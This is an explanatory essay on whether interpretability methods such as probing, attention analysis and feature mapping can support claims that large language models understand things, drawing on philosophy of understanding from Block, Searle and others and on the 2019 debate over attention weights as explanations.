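# Whether explainability methods for large language models can support claims about what models understand

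## From reading a model's internals to saying that it understands

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text. It represents words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers can train a small second program on the model's vectors for many words, then have it predict from the vector for "raven" which properties people list for ravens. If the program ranks "bird" near the top, it is easy to conclude that the model knows ravens are birds.

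Much larger claims about what language models know or understand rest on the same kind of reasoning. Someone measures something inside the model, finds that it corresponds to a property people care about, and concludes that the model understands that property. These measurements come from explanation methods, which provide information about how or why a model behaves as it does. Researchers disagree about how far the results can support claims about understanding.

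### Inside a language model

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Names often take more than one token. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the names of places and historical figures through an open model, Pythia-2.8B, whose tokenizer split 97% of them. The model looks up each token's embedding, a fixed vector, in a table. The embedding for "raven" is the same in "the raven flew off" as in "raven hair". In BERT, a 2018 Google model that many papers on explanation methods still use, an embedding has 768 numbers.

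The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Every layer reads the running vectors, computes an update and adds it to them. By the middle of the stack, the vector at "raven" holds information about the rest of the sentence as well as the word itself. A town whose name spans three tokens has no single embedding, so the model must assemble any information it has about the town in the later layers. A model's activations at a given layer and position are the numbers it computes there while processing an input.

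Attention heads move information between positions. In the standard account, which Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, set out, a head turns the vector at each position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^T k_j)}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i^T k_l)} \qquad o_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

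The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share that position $j$ gets in the head's output $o_i$ at position $i$. In "The raven spread its wings", a head's attention weight from "its" to "raven" might be 0.8. The head's output at "its" would then consist mostly of the value vector from "raven". The version of BERT that Clark and colleagues studied has twelve heads in each of twelve layers, 144 in all. Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, which changes the vector at each position separately.

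Most language models end by turning the vector at the last position into a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, over a huge body of text, so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. BERT's main training task is a variation on this, in which it predicts blanked-out words from the text on both sides. If a network holds the fact that a raven is a bird, it acquired that fact as a by-product of predicting words, not from a table of animals. Nobody knows beforehand where the fact is stored or in what form, so researchers need special methods to find it.

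### Three ways of reading the internals

Attention analysis interprets a model's attention weights. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a head that attends from "Labradoodle" to "dog", which leads an analyst to conclude that the head captures the relation between a breed and its kind. Clark and colleagues analyzed BERT's heads this way, treating the word with the most weight as the head's prediction, and found heads that match particular grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its direct object.

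Probing usually works on activations. Researchers run examples labelled for some property through the language model, save the activations at some layer, and train a separate, usually simple model, the probe, to predict the labels from them. If the probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the property can be decoded from the activations, but this does not show that the language model uses that information.

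Feature mapping, also called property inference, predicts a whole list of properties at once from the vector of a single word. The lists come from feature norms, datasets in which people have listed or rated the properties of common concepts. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these datasets, the McRae norms, which covers 541 concrete nouns and includes "bird", "animal" and "scavenger" in its entry for "raven". The claim about the raven is based on this method.

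### What researchers conclude from the results

Abdelhalim and colleagues write that attention analysis and property inference are "widely treated as evidence for what LLMs supposedly understand". The papers differ a good deal in how much they claim about what models understand.

Many papers go no further than saying that a model "encodes" information. In *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021) describe the usual inference that if a probe succeeds, the vectors encode the information. They add that such evidence is indirect. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) starts from the same inference, then proposes using probes to monitor whether a model is "thinking" about a concept, and puts the verb in quotation marks.

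Other papers use the word "know". Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, describe their study as "probing the internal representations of LLMs as a means to reveal what they know". They gave four models sentences such as "the tiger punched the panther" and "the panther punched the tiger" and tested whether the models' internal representations distinguished attacker from victim. They count telling the two apart as understanding a sentence in a minimal sense. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) base the claim in their title on a probe that predicts, from a model's activations partway through a problem, whether the answer the model has reached is correct.

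In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues had models name the thing that a description fits and extracted the models' internal vectors during the task. Similarity scores computed from LLaMA3-70B's vectors correlated with human similarity ratings at 0.776, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older set of fixed word vectors. From this and related tests, including comparisons with brain activity, the researchers conclude that human-like conceptual representations can arise from language prediction alone. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of direction, distance and topology, presents its tests as a finer-grained look at LLMs' "concept understanding".

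Denning and colleagues argue that internal evidence gets closer to a model's underlying competence than its answers to questions do. A question about the "agent" of a sentence also tests whether the model can handle the word "agent" and the format of the question. A correct answer could come from a shallow shortcut or a memorised template, and answers change with the wording of the prompt. These are fair reasons to examine a model's internals, but they leave open what one may conclude from what one finds there.

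Explainability research also uses "understanding" to mean people's understanding of a model, which is easily confused with the model's own understanding. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines explainability as the ability to make a model's internal logic and outputs understandable to humans. Neither kind of understanding implies the other. Engineers understand a pocket calculator completely, but that is no reason to say that the calculator understands arithmetic. A person can understand chess very well even though no neuroscientist can explain how her brain does it. A method might therefore help engineers debug a model without showing whether the model understands anything.

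### The argument in five premises

Few papers write out every step between a positive result and a claim of understanding. In full, for some property Z, the argument runs like this:

1. The method gives a positive result for property Z.
2. The result is due to the model and is not an artefact.
3. The model uses the information.
4. The state that carries the information represents Z and not some correlate of Z.
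5. That representation is connected and general enough for understanding Z.

Conclusion: the model understands Z.

For the raven, Z is the property of being a bird. If premise 1 is false, "bird" can't be read from the vector for "raven", and the argument has no evidence to start from. Whether a property can be read can depend on which part of the model is tested. Denning and colleagues trained classifiers on the models' hidden units (the individual numbers in a layer's vector) to tell whether two sentences agreed on who did what to whom. Accuracy was mostly below 0.6, where chance is 0.5. A classifier trained on the attention patterns of a single head in BERT reached 0.79, so a study of the hidden units alone would have missed most of this information.

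If premise 2 is false, the score reflects the test rather than the model. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a probe can compute the property on its own, or even memorise the labels, so that its score reflects the probe's ability to learn. The dataset can also affect the score. Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that much of the success of property inference comes from the shape of the feature norms. The usual safeguard is a control, such as a rerun with shuffled properties, which shows what score the method gives when the structure it is meant to find is absent.

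If premise 3 is false, the model doesn't use the information even though it is in the vector. The probe has then found something that doesn't affect how the model continues a sentence about ravens. Zhang and colleagues found a version of this problem. Their models tended to go on reasoning after they had reached a correct answer. When the researchers let the probe decide when to stop, the models produced 24% fewer tokens with no loss in performance. The paper's title says that models know when they are right, but the paper also reports that they fail to exploit this information, at least for deciding when to stop.

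Premise 4 can fail even when the model relies on the state. Words for birds often appear near "nest", "feather" and "wing", and a state that tracks this pattern will match the property of being a bird for ravens and sparrows, but perhaps not for penguins or bats. If the state tracks that pattern, the model relies on something that usually accompanies Z, and the conclusion names the wrong property. Barenholtz raises this objection to well-known results on places, dates, pain and emotion. The names of neighbouring towns tend to appear with similar words, so a probe might recover rough coordinates from word associations even if the model has not built a map. When he repeated the analyses with fixed word vectors, much of the decoding still worked, although the language models did better on several tasks.

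Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that machine learning researchers sometimes call any intermediate pattern of activation a representation. Philosophers require an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and thereby guide behaviour. They also ask what makes such a component stand for cats rather than cat-shaped things. Premise 4 needs the philosophers' sense of "represents", which includes guiding behaviour, so the question of use comes before it.

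Premise 5 concerns the remaining step, from representing to understanding. If it is false, the model's state for "bird" is too isolated or too narrow to amount to understanding. It might work in only one kind of sentence, or have no link to laying eggs or hatching from them. Accounts of understanding differ on how connected and general the state must be. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that LLMs have robust representations but explicitly leaves open whether these constitute concepts, beliefs, knowledge or understanding.

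If a premise is false, the argument doesn't support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. The score for "raven" could be entirely an artefact even if the model knows that ravens are birds. Some claims also don't need all five premises. The claim that a property can be decoded from the activations needs only the first two.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) covers most of the steps from a model's internals to a claim of understanding for a single case, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello from a transcript of the game so far. Probes recover the state of the board from the network's activations. When experimenters change the internal state but not the transcript, the predicted moves change to match those that would be legal on the altered board. The paper adds that the internal variable plausibly tracks the real board, and concludes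 that "the system has achieved a systematic understanding of the Othello game".

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the first simple, linear probes did badly on the Othello board, and that only more complex ones reduced the error rate, to as little as 1.7%. A sceptic can accept these measurements and still argue that, if the information is that tangled, perhaps the network does not represent the board at all, any more than a climate model understands the jet streams that appear in it. The comparison bears on premise 4, but later work weakens it by finding a simpler encoding of the board than the first probes had suggested. For premise 5, the case for understanding in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* depends on that paper's own definition of systematic understanding.

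## What it means to say that a model understands

Premise 5 is that a model's representation must be connected and general enough for understanding. Nobody can test that without first saying what understanding requires. Some philosophers think understanding is just reliable performance. Others require a grasp of connections, a link between words and the things they stand for, or a conscious experience of grasping something. These accounts differ on whether anything inside a model is relevant to whether it understands.

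### Reliable performance

On the simplest account, a system understands a subject if it reliably says and does what someone who understands the subject would. People mostly judge one another this way, as when an examiner tests whether a student understands photosynthesis by asking questions about it.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block formulated this account carefully before attacking it. He writes about intelligence, meaning roughly the possession of thought or reason, but the argument also applies to understanding. He starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool, which is a problem for any definition that relies on them. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed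 "My father is afraid of everybody", it printed one of its stock replies about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

Block therefore drops the judge. He also allows for intelligent beings who are paralysed or choose to play dumb, since they still have the ability to answer well. He ends up defining intelligence as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of verbal inputs.

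Current models do very well by standards of this kind. In "The Mathocalypse", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, 2026, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture, open since 2002, concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Models still fail at some things that people find easy, but the dispute about understanding is now more about how they do hard tasks than whether they can.

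### A machine that looks up its answers

To show that performance isn't enough, Block describes a machine that answers sensibly but has nothing going on inside worth calling thought. The number of strings of sentences that a person can type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers going through all of them and keeping the ones that read as conversations in which one side always responds sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

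The machine stores these conversations. When the interrogator types sentence A, it finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints the second sentence, B. When the interrogator then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints the fourth sentence. It can go on like this for the full hour, whatever the interrogator types.

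The machine meets the definition, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

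This doesn't mean that a system has to work like a human brain. Block imagines Martians who behave just as people do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument excludes at least one kind of processing, the lookup machine's, but doesn't settle which kinds qualify. He writes that the machine lacks a certain "richness" and that he wishes he could say more about what that is.

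An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block does the sum himself. He takes an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences to the hour. That gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the performance account is a claim about what intelligence is, so a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

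The more serious reply accepts that the machine is unintelligent but denies that its processing is the reason. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour. If so, someone can agree that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster and still keep the performance account. But the fault is hard to find. The machine can't discuss news that broke after the programmers finished, but Block points out that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe couldn't either. The machine's table can even include sensible reactions to being told the news. The machine can converse for only an hour, but people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

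No language model is a lookup machine of this kind. A model with a trillion parameters could hold only a negligible fraction of $10^{1500}$ conversations even if each parameter stored a whole one, so it has to produce most of its replies in some other way. But Block also describes a smaller hybrid, with a limited stock of stored conversations and a set of tricks like Weizenbaum's. He thinks it might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation. Sceptics have something like the hybrid in mind when they say that language models rely on memorised text and shallow rules of thumb.

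A high score doesn't settle whether the sceptics are right, because many different algorithms can carry out the same task, as Williams and colleagues note. They add that behaviour can still help to tell the algorithms apart. A system that relies on stored cases will tend to fail on different inputs from one that applies a general rule, so unusual inputs and patterns of error are worth studying alongside the internals.

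### Grasping connections

A person can know an isolated fact, but it is odd to speak of understanding one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the things people try to understand seem more structured and interconnected than the things they know. Even understanding a spilled cup of coffee involves connecting it with the knee that jostled the table. *The Value of Understanding* (Grimm, 2011) traces the idea to the Greek word *episteme*, which some scholars think is closer to "understanding" than to "knowledge". On their reading, the Greeks sought the ability to see how the parts of the world are systematically related. *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) discusses a view that understanding is a matter of seeing how pieces of information "hang together". Jonathan Kvanvig similarly describes it as a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual links between them.

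The philosopher Duncan Pritchard uses an example to show that someone can know an explanation without understanding it. A father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now has the correct explanation, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, and he couldn't say whether switching off the power would have helped. In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills describes what the boy lacks as control over the relationship between cause and effect. Someone with this control can explain this fire and similar ones, and can draw the right conclusion when the facts are different. Similarly, Henk de Regt says scientists find a theory intelligible when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. On all these views, understanding lets a person handle new cases, which the boy can't do by repeating what his father told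 him.

The lookup machine is a problem for this account too. It prints the right explanation when asked about a different fire, because a programmer foresaw the question. If understanding were only a set of abilities to say the right thing, the machine would understand. To exclude it, the account must add that these abilities come from something in the system that holds the connections.

Dellsén argues in *Beyond Explanation* that one understands a phenomenon if and only if one grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the network of dependence relations it stands in. The more accurate and comprehensive the model, the greater the understanding. For the fire, such a model would include the current, the heat, the insulation and the dry timber, and would correctly represent which of them depends on which. Dellsén developed the account for scientific understanding in general,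 not for neural networks, but one could look for such a structure in a network. The lookup machine lacks this structure because its entry for one fire has no connection to its entry for the next.

Whether a language model can understand, on the connections account, depends on what "grasp" means. If grasping a model means having it and being able to reason with it, a neural network might do that. If it means the experience of seeing how things fit together, the connections account becomes an account of conscious understanding. Philosophers who write about people rarely have to choose between these meanings, because in people the ability and the experience usually come together.

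### Three varieties and their internal structures

The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz read "grasp" functionally. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* distinguishes three varieties of understanding by what the model connects, and ties each to a structure that researchers could find inside the model.

| Variety | What the model connects | Internal structure |
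|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing or property | A feature |
| State-of-the-world | Things and properties that happen to go together | Links between features |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit |

A model with conceptual understanding of the Golden Gate Bridge has a feature for it, a direction in activation space that becomes active however the text describes the bridge. The feature is active for both "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and "the iconic 'International Orange' bridge", although the two phrases have no words in common. Beckmann and Queloz also count links that belong to the content of a concept, such as the one between "cat" and "mammal", as part of conceptual understanding.

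State-of-the-world understanding concerns facts that could have been otherwise. Marie Curie was a physicist, but nothing in the concept of Marie Curie required it. In the model, understanding this fact corresponds to a learned link, mostly in the weights of the feed-forward networks, through which activity in the "Marie Curie" feature produces activity in the "physicist" feature. Training fixes such links, so they give the model a static picture of the world. State-of-the-world understanding can also be dynamic, where the model updates its picture as it reads, for instance when the pieces on a game board change.

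Principled understanding requires a circuit that carries out a general procedure and gives correct answers for a whole class of problems, including ones the model never met in training. The main example is a small network that learned to do addition on a circle, like the hours on a clock. Some circuits continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the last time. This works for any sequence, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* doesn't count it as principled understanding because it connects no facts. The paper also separates "crystallized" understanding, which relies on procedures formed in training, from "fluid" understanding, which is the ability to work out the rule behind a new kind of problem on the spot, and a model could have a great deal of the first and little of the second.

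These definitions are useful because they turn a vague question into several that researchers can investigate. It is less clear that all three varieties should be called understanding. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish understanding from the mere accumulation of facts, but a single link from Marie Curie to "physicist" looks like an accumulated fact. The boy in Pritchard's example has a link of that kind between the fire and the wiring. Recognising the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions seems closer to having a concept of the bridge than to understanding bridges. The dynamic picture, in which facts are connected and change together, is nearer to what Dellsén describes, and principled understanding is the nearest to what Hills and de Regt mean. A paper could show that a model has conceptual understanding of ravens in this sense, but most readers would take the phrase to mean a good deal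 more than the paper had shown.

### Contact between words and the world

A different tradition starts from the fact that words are about things. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. Understanding an utterance, on this definition, means recovering that intention. They argue that a system trained only on text can't learn to do this because its training data contains only the expressions, without the intentions behind them.

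In Bender and Koller's example, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can send something vaguely encouraging. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so Bender and Koller say it couldn't help her.

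A current model could write at length about bears and sticks, so this part of the example is dated, but the underlying point doesn't depend on it. Bender and Koller also say that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a group of objects, because it has learned which words go with "coconut" but has never encountered one.

Critics reply that reference to things is only one part of meaning. Knowing what "coconut" means also involves knowing that coconuts grow on palms and have hard shells, which the octopus could learn from messages. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning through the roles that concepts play in relation to one another. They added that a model's architecture and training objective can't show whether it has such meanings, so researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.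 This part of meaning therefore falls under the connections account.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend a stronger claim. They take seriously the worry that a model trained on text has never seen a rainbow or handled a hammer, but conclude that this doesn't prevent its activations from representing rainbows and hammers. Their case depends on what makes an internal state a representation, which is itself disputed. Bender and Koller's argument also applies only to systems that learn from text alone. They allow that a model might learn some meaning from text combined with other data, and many models now train on images as well.

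### The Chinese Room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues that no program is enough for understanding, however it works and whatever input it receives. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A person asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's program could draw similar inferences from stored information about restaurants. Searle uses "strong AI" for the view that such a program literally understands the story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a weaker view, that computers only simulate thought, which can be useful in the same way as simulating the weather.

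Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, though he knows no Chinese. He follows rules in English for which characters to hand back when others come in, recognising the characters by their shapes. People outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the characters he returns "answers". His answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running these rules as a program would do nothing more than he does, so Searle concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

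Searle's argument differs from Block's argument about the lookup machine. Block thinks a table of stored replies is the wrong kind of processing, but that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems might well be intelligent. Searle says explicitly that differences in processing are not his point. He writes that programs have "only a syntax but no semantics", and argues that a man could carry out any program by hand without understanding anything. Even if one section of the man's rule book came into use at every mention of hamburgers, its rules would still be about symbols that mean nothing to him.

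The best-known answer is the systems reply. The man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and the system does understand. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rules and do every step in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders can say that he would then contain two systems, one for English and one for Chinese, and that asking the English speaker what he understands doesn't show what the Chinese system understands. Searle finds this absurd. He says the English part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. He accuses his opponents of insisting without argument that the system must understand. But his description of the Chinese part also assumes what he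 needs to prove, because the two sides disagree about whether its states are about hamburgers.

Searle has a further objection to the systems reply. At some level of description a stomach processes information too, so if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand things. A defender could reasonably answer that a story-reading system might have states that correspond to the customer, the hamburger and the unpaid bill and work together to produce an answer about them, whereas a stomach has none. Investigators could check whether the system has such states. Searle would say that any such correspondence exists only in people's interpretation of the system.

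Searle argues that connecting the program to the world wouldn't make it understand. Suppose the room is inside a robot, and some of the characters come from its camera while others move its arms. The man receives more characters but still doesn't learn what they stand for. Searle thinks simulating a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron wouldn't help either, because the man could reproduce the pattern of firings by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he considers brains to be machines. He says brains understand because of their biological causal powers, and that something made of other materials might have those powers too, but running a program isn't enough to produce them.

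### Conscious grasp

Searle's paper is about intentionality, the property of being about something, but his test is first-personal, since the reader is supposed to imagine being in the room and notice that understanding is missing. Some philosophers think that at least one kind of understanding consists in the experience itself. McSweeney, in *Understanding in Science and Philosophy*, calls it "grasping" or "phenomenal understanding". Her example is Mary, a character from the philosophy of mind who has lived in a black and white laboratory. When Mary steps outside and sees a red rose, she comes to understand what it is for a rose to be red, even if she learns no new fact that she could state.

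If understanding requires conscious experience, a model could contain every connection that Dellsén or Beckmann and Queloz ask for and still not understand, because it might not be conscious. Goldstein and Levinstein mostly set such views aside. They restrict their case to theories that explain representation through physical processes, and say it is hard to tell whether an AI system could have the basic phenomenal properties that some rival theories require.

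### What explanation methods could establish

If understanding is only a matter of performance, explanation methods are not needed to establish it. On this view, if a model correctly answers every sort of question about ravens, it understands ravens, whether or not a probe finds "bird" in its vector for "raven". Internal evidence might help researchers predict how the model will answer untested questions, but it would then be evidence about future performance, which more testing could also provide.

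The five-premise argument could succeed only on the connections account. That account requires that the connections exist inside the system and affect how it processes information, and explanation methods can supply evidence for or against both. Finding "bird" in the vector for "raven" would be a small first step. A researcher would also want to find the links from "bird" to eggs, feathers and flight, and to show that the model relies on them when it draws a conclusion about a bird it has never read about. If the model instead retrieved a stored sentence every time, that would count against understanding, however good its answers were.

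Internal evidence can partly show whether a model has contact with the world. Researchers can test whether a picture of a raven and the word "raven" lead to the same internal state, or whether a model's states for towns are arranged as the towns are. But they can't establish reference from the internals alone, for a reason Hilary Putnam made familiar in the 1970s with an example about water. In a similar example, people on a distant planet use "raven" for a different black bird, and by coincidence they have written exactly the same texts as people on Earth. A network trained there in the same way would end up with the same weights, and every probe would give the same result. If reference depends on contact with things, its word "raven" would refer to the other bird. To know what a model's words refer to, researchers must know something about where its training data came from and how people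 use its output.

Under the conscious account, explanation methods cannot by themselves show that a model understands. They describe structure and function, and inferring experience from these requires a theory of consciousness. Some theories tie consciousness to how a system is organised, and someone who accepts one of them could treat a model's internals as relevant evidence, but the probe results would not justify accepting the theory. Searle's position leaves a similar gap, because he thinks understanding depends on causal powers that a description of a program does not capture. Researchers who conclude from internal evidence alone that a model understands something are therefore relying on the connections account or something close to it, even if they never mention an account of understanding in their papers.

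## Attention weights as evidence

On the connections account, showing that a model understands something means showing that it links that thing to others. Attention weights seem like a convenient place to look for such links because each weight is assigned to a pair of positions in the text. When researchers draw the weights as lines between words, the lines often connect words that a linguist would also connect.

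### What a weight multiplies

A head's output is an average of value vectors weighted by attention, $o_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Most models divide each query-key score by $\sqrt{d}$ before turning the scores into weights, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector. This keeps the scores from growing with $d$.

Suppose a head is computing its output at "Labradoodle" and can draw on three tokens: "Labradoodle" itself, "dog" and a full stop. The scaled scores are 0, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. A value vector in BERT has 64 numbers, but two are enough for the example.

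| Token | Score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labradoodle | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 0) | (0.090, 0) |
| dog | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.980) |
| full stop | 2 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0) | (0.067, 0) |

The output is the sum of the last column, about (0.16, 0.98). The full stop has two thirds of the weight but adds almost nothing, because its value vector is very short. Nearly all of the output comes from "dog", which has a quarter of the weight.

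A long value vector can still carry the wrong information. The head computes it from the running vector with a learned matrix, which keeps some of the running vector's information and drops the rest. A head could attend strongly to "dog" and copy only the fact that it is a singular noun.

### From a weight to a relation

Abdelhalim and colleagues point out that two assumptions are needed to infer from a high weight between "Labradoodle" and "dog" that the model represents a Labradoodle as a kind of dog. The continuity assumption is that the vector at a position still represents the token that entered there. If this is false, the weight connects two positions but not necessarily two words. The influence assumption is that a high weight means a large effect on what the model computes. This is a version of premise 3, that the model uses the information.

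The inference can fail even if both assumptions hold. A head that links words on the same topic would also attend from "Labradoodle" to "dog", but it would attend to "leash" too. It would track association rather than kinds, which is the problem premise 4 is about.

### Heads that match grammar

The best early evidence for reading attention this way came from tests of grammar. Clark and colleagues tested BERT's attention heads on newspaper sentences in which linguists had marked which word depends on which. They compared the heads with a rule that always guesses the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word to the right, using the best distance for each grammatical relation.

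| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance guess |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun ("the" to "dog") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies ("stock" to "market") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Picking the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates the scores a little, but it can hardly explain a gap of more than 40 points. But no single head does well at grammar as a whole, and for some relations the best head is no better than always choosing the word a fixed distance away. Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing, choosing a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. A rule that looks for a matching main word was right 52% of the time, and a more elaborate set of rules 69%.

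Clark and colleagues also trained a probe that combined the weights of all the heads with fixed word vectors. For 77% of words, it correctly identified the word they depend on. When they randomised everything in BERT except its embeddings, the same probe scored only 30%, so its accuracy did not come from the probe's own training alone. A fairer comparison may be the 58% that a small network reached using only word vectors and the distances between words. Even so, BERT's attention clearly contains information about English grammar, which is enough for premises 1 and 2.

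It isn't enough for premise 3, and Clark and colleagues don't say it is. They wanted to know what BERT had learned, so they count it as a finding if a head tracks a grammatical relation, even if the model doesn't always use that head in a particular task.

### The 2019 debate

Other researchers used attention to explain individual predictions, for example by highlighting the words in a film review that received the most weight. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether such highlighting is justified. It mostly studied recurrent networks, an older design, that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer then weights these vectors, and the network makes its prediction from the weighted sum.

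Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. They deleted words one at a time and compared the effect on the prediction with the weights. For film reviews, the rank correlation averaged about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For telling posts about baseball from posts about hockey, it was 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other. Agreement was much better in a simple network that processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network was the problem because it mixes information from other words into each word's vector before it reaches the attention layer, which would violate the continuity assumption.

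Jain and Wallace also expected different weights to give different predictions. In one negative review, the network's weights favoured the word "waste". They found another set of weights that favoured "was", and the network's output stayed at 0.01, firmly negative. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Across their datasets, they often found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few telling words determine those predictions.

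Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that nobody had shown that a network would ever produce these alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

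They first checked whether the networks needed attention at all. When they forced all the weights to be equal, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey task. Changing the weights could hardly have mattered there, so the task could not test whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes task, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

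Next they trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible. This worked, though the weights changed less than the ones Jain and Wallace had set by hand. On film reviews, one network scored 0.906, as good as the original, and its attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

They then gave both sets of weights to a much simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights, but only 0.700 with weights from an imitator. The imitators' weights worked much worse than the original weights on three of the four tasks, and just as well on the fourth, which concerned types of anaemia. So the original weights contained information about which words matter, even though a network could make the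 same predictions without them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to people, while a faithful one describes how the model reached its prediction. They accept that their results should make people hesitate to treat attention as the only faithful explanation.

Some later work narrowed the disagreement. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training an imitator failed to produce different weights on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. How freely the weights can vary therefore depends on the task.

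Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that an attention head's output often does not determine its weights. In the simplest case, two tokens have the same value vector, so weight can move from one to the other without changing the output. Weights can also change without affecting the output in a long text, because there are more value vectors than dimensions and some are combinations of others. For $n$ tokens and value vectors of dimension $d_v$, there are at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions in which the weights can change while the output stays the same. With 512 tokens and BERT's 64-dimensional value vectors, there are at least 447 such directions.

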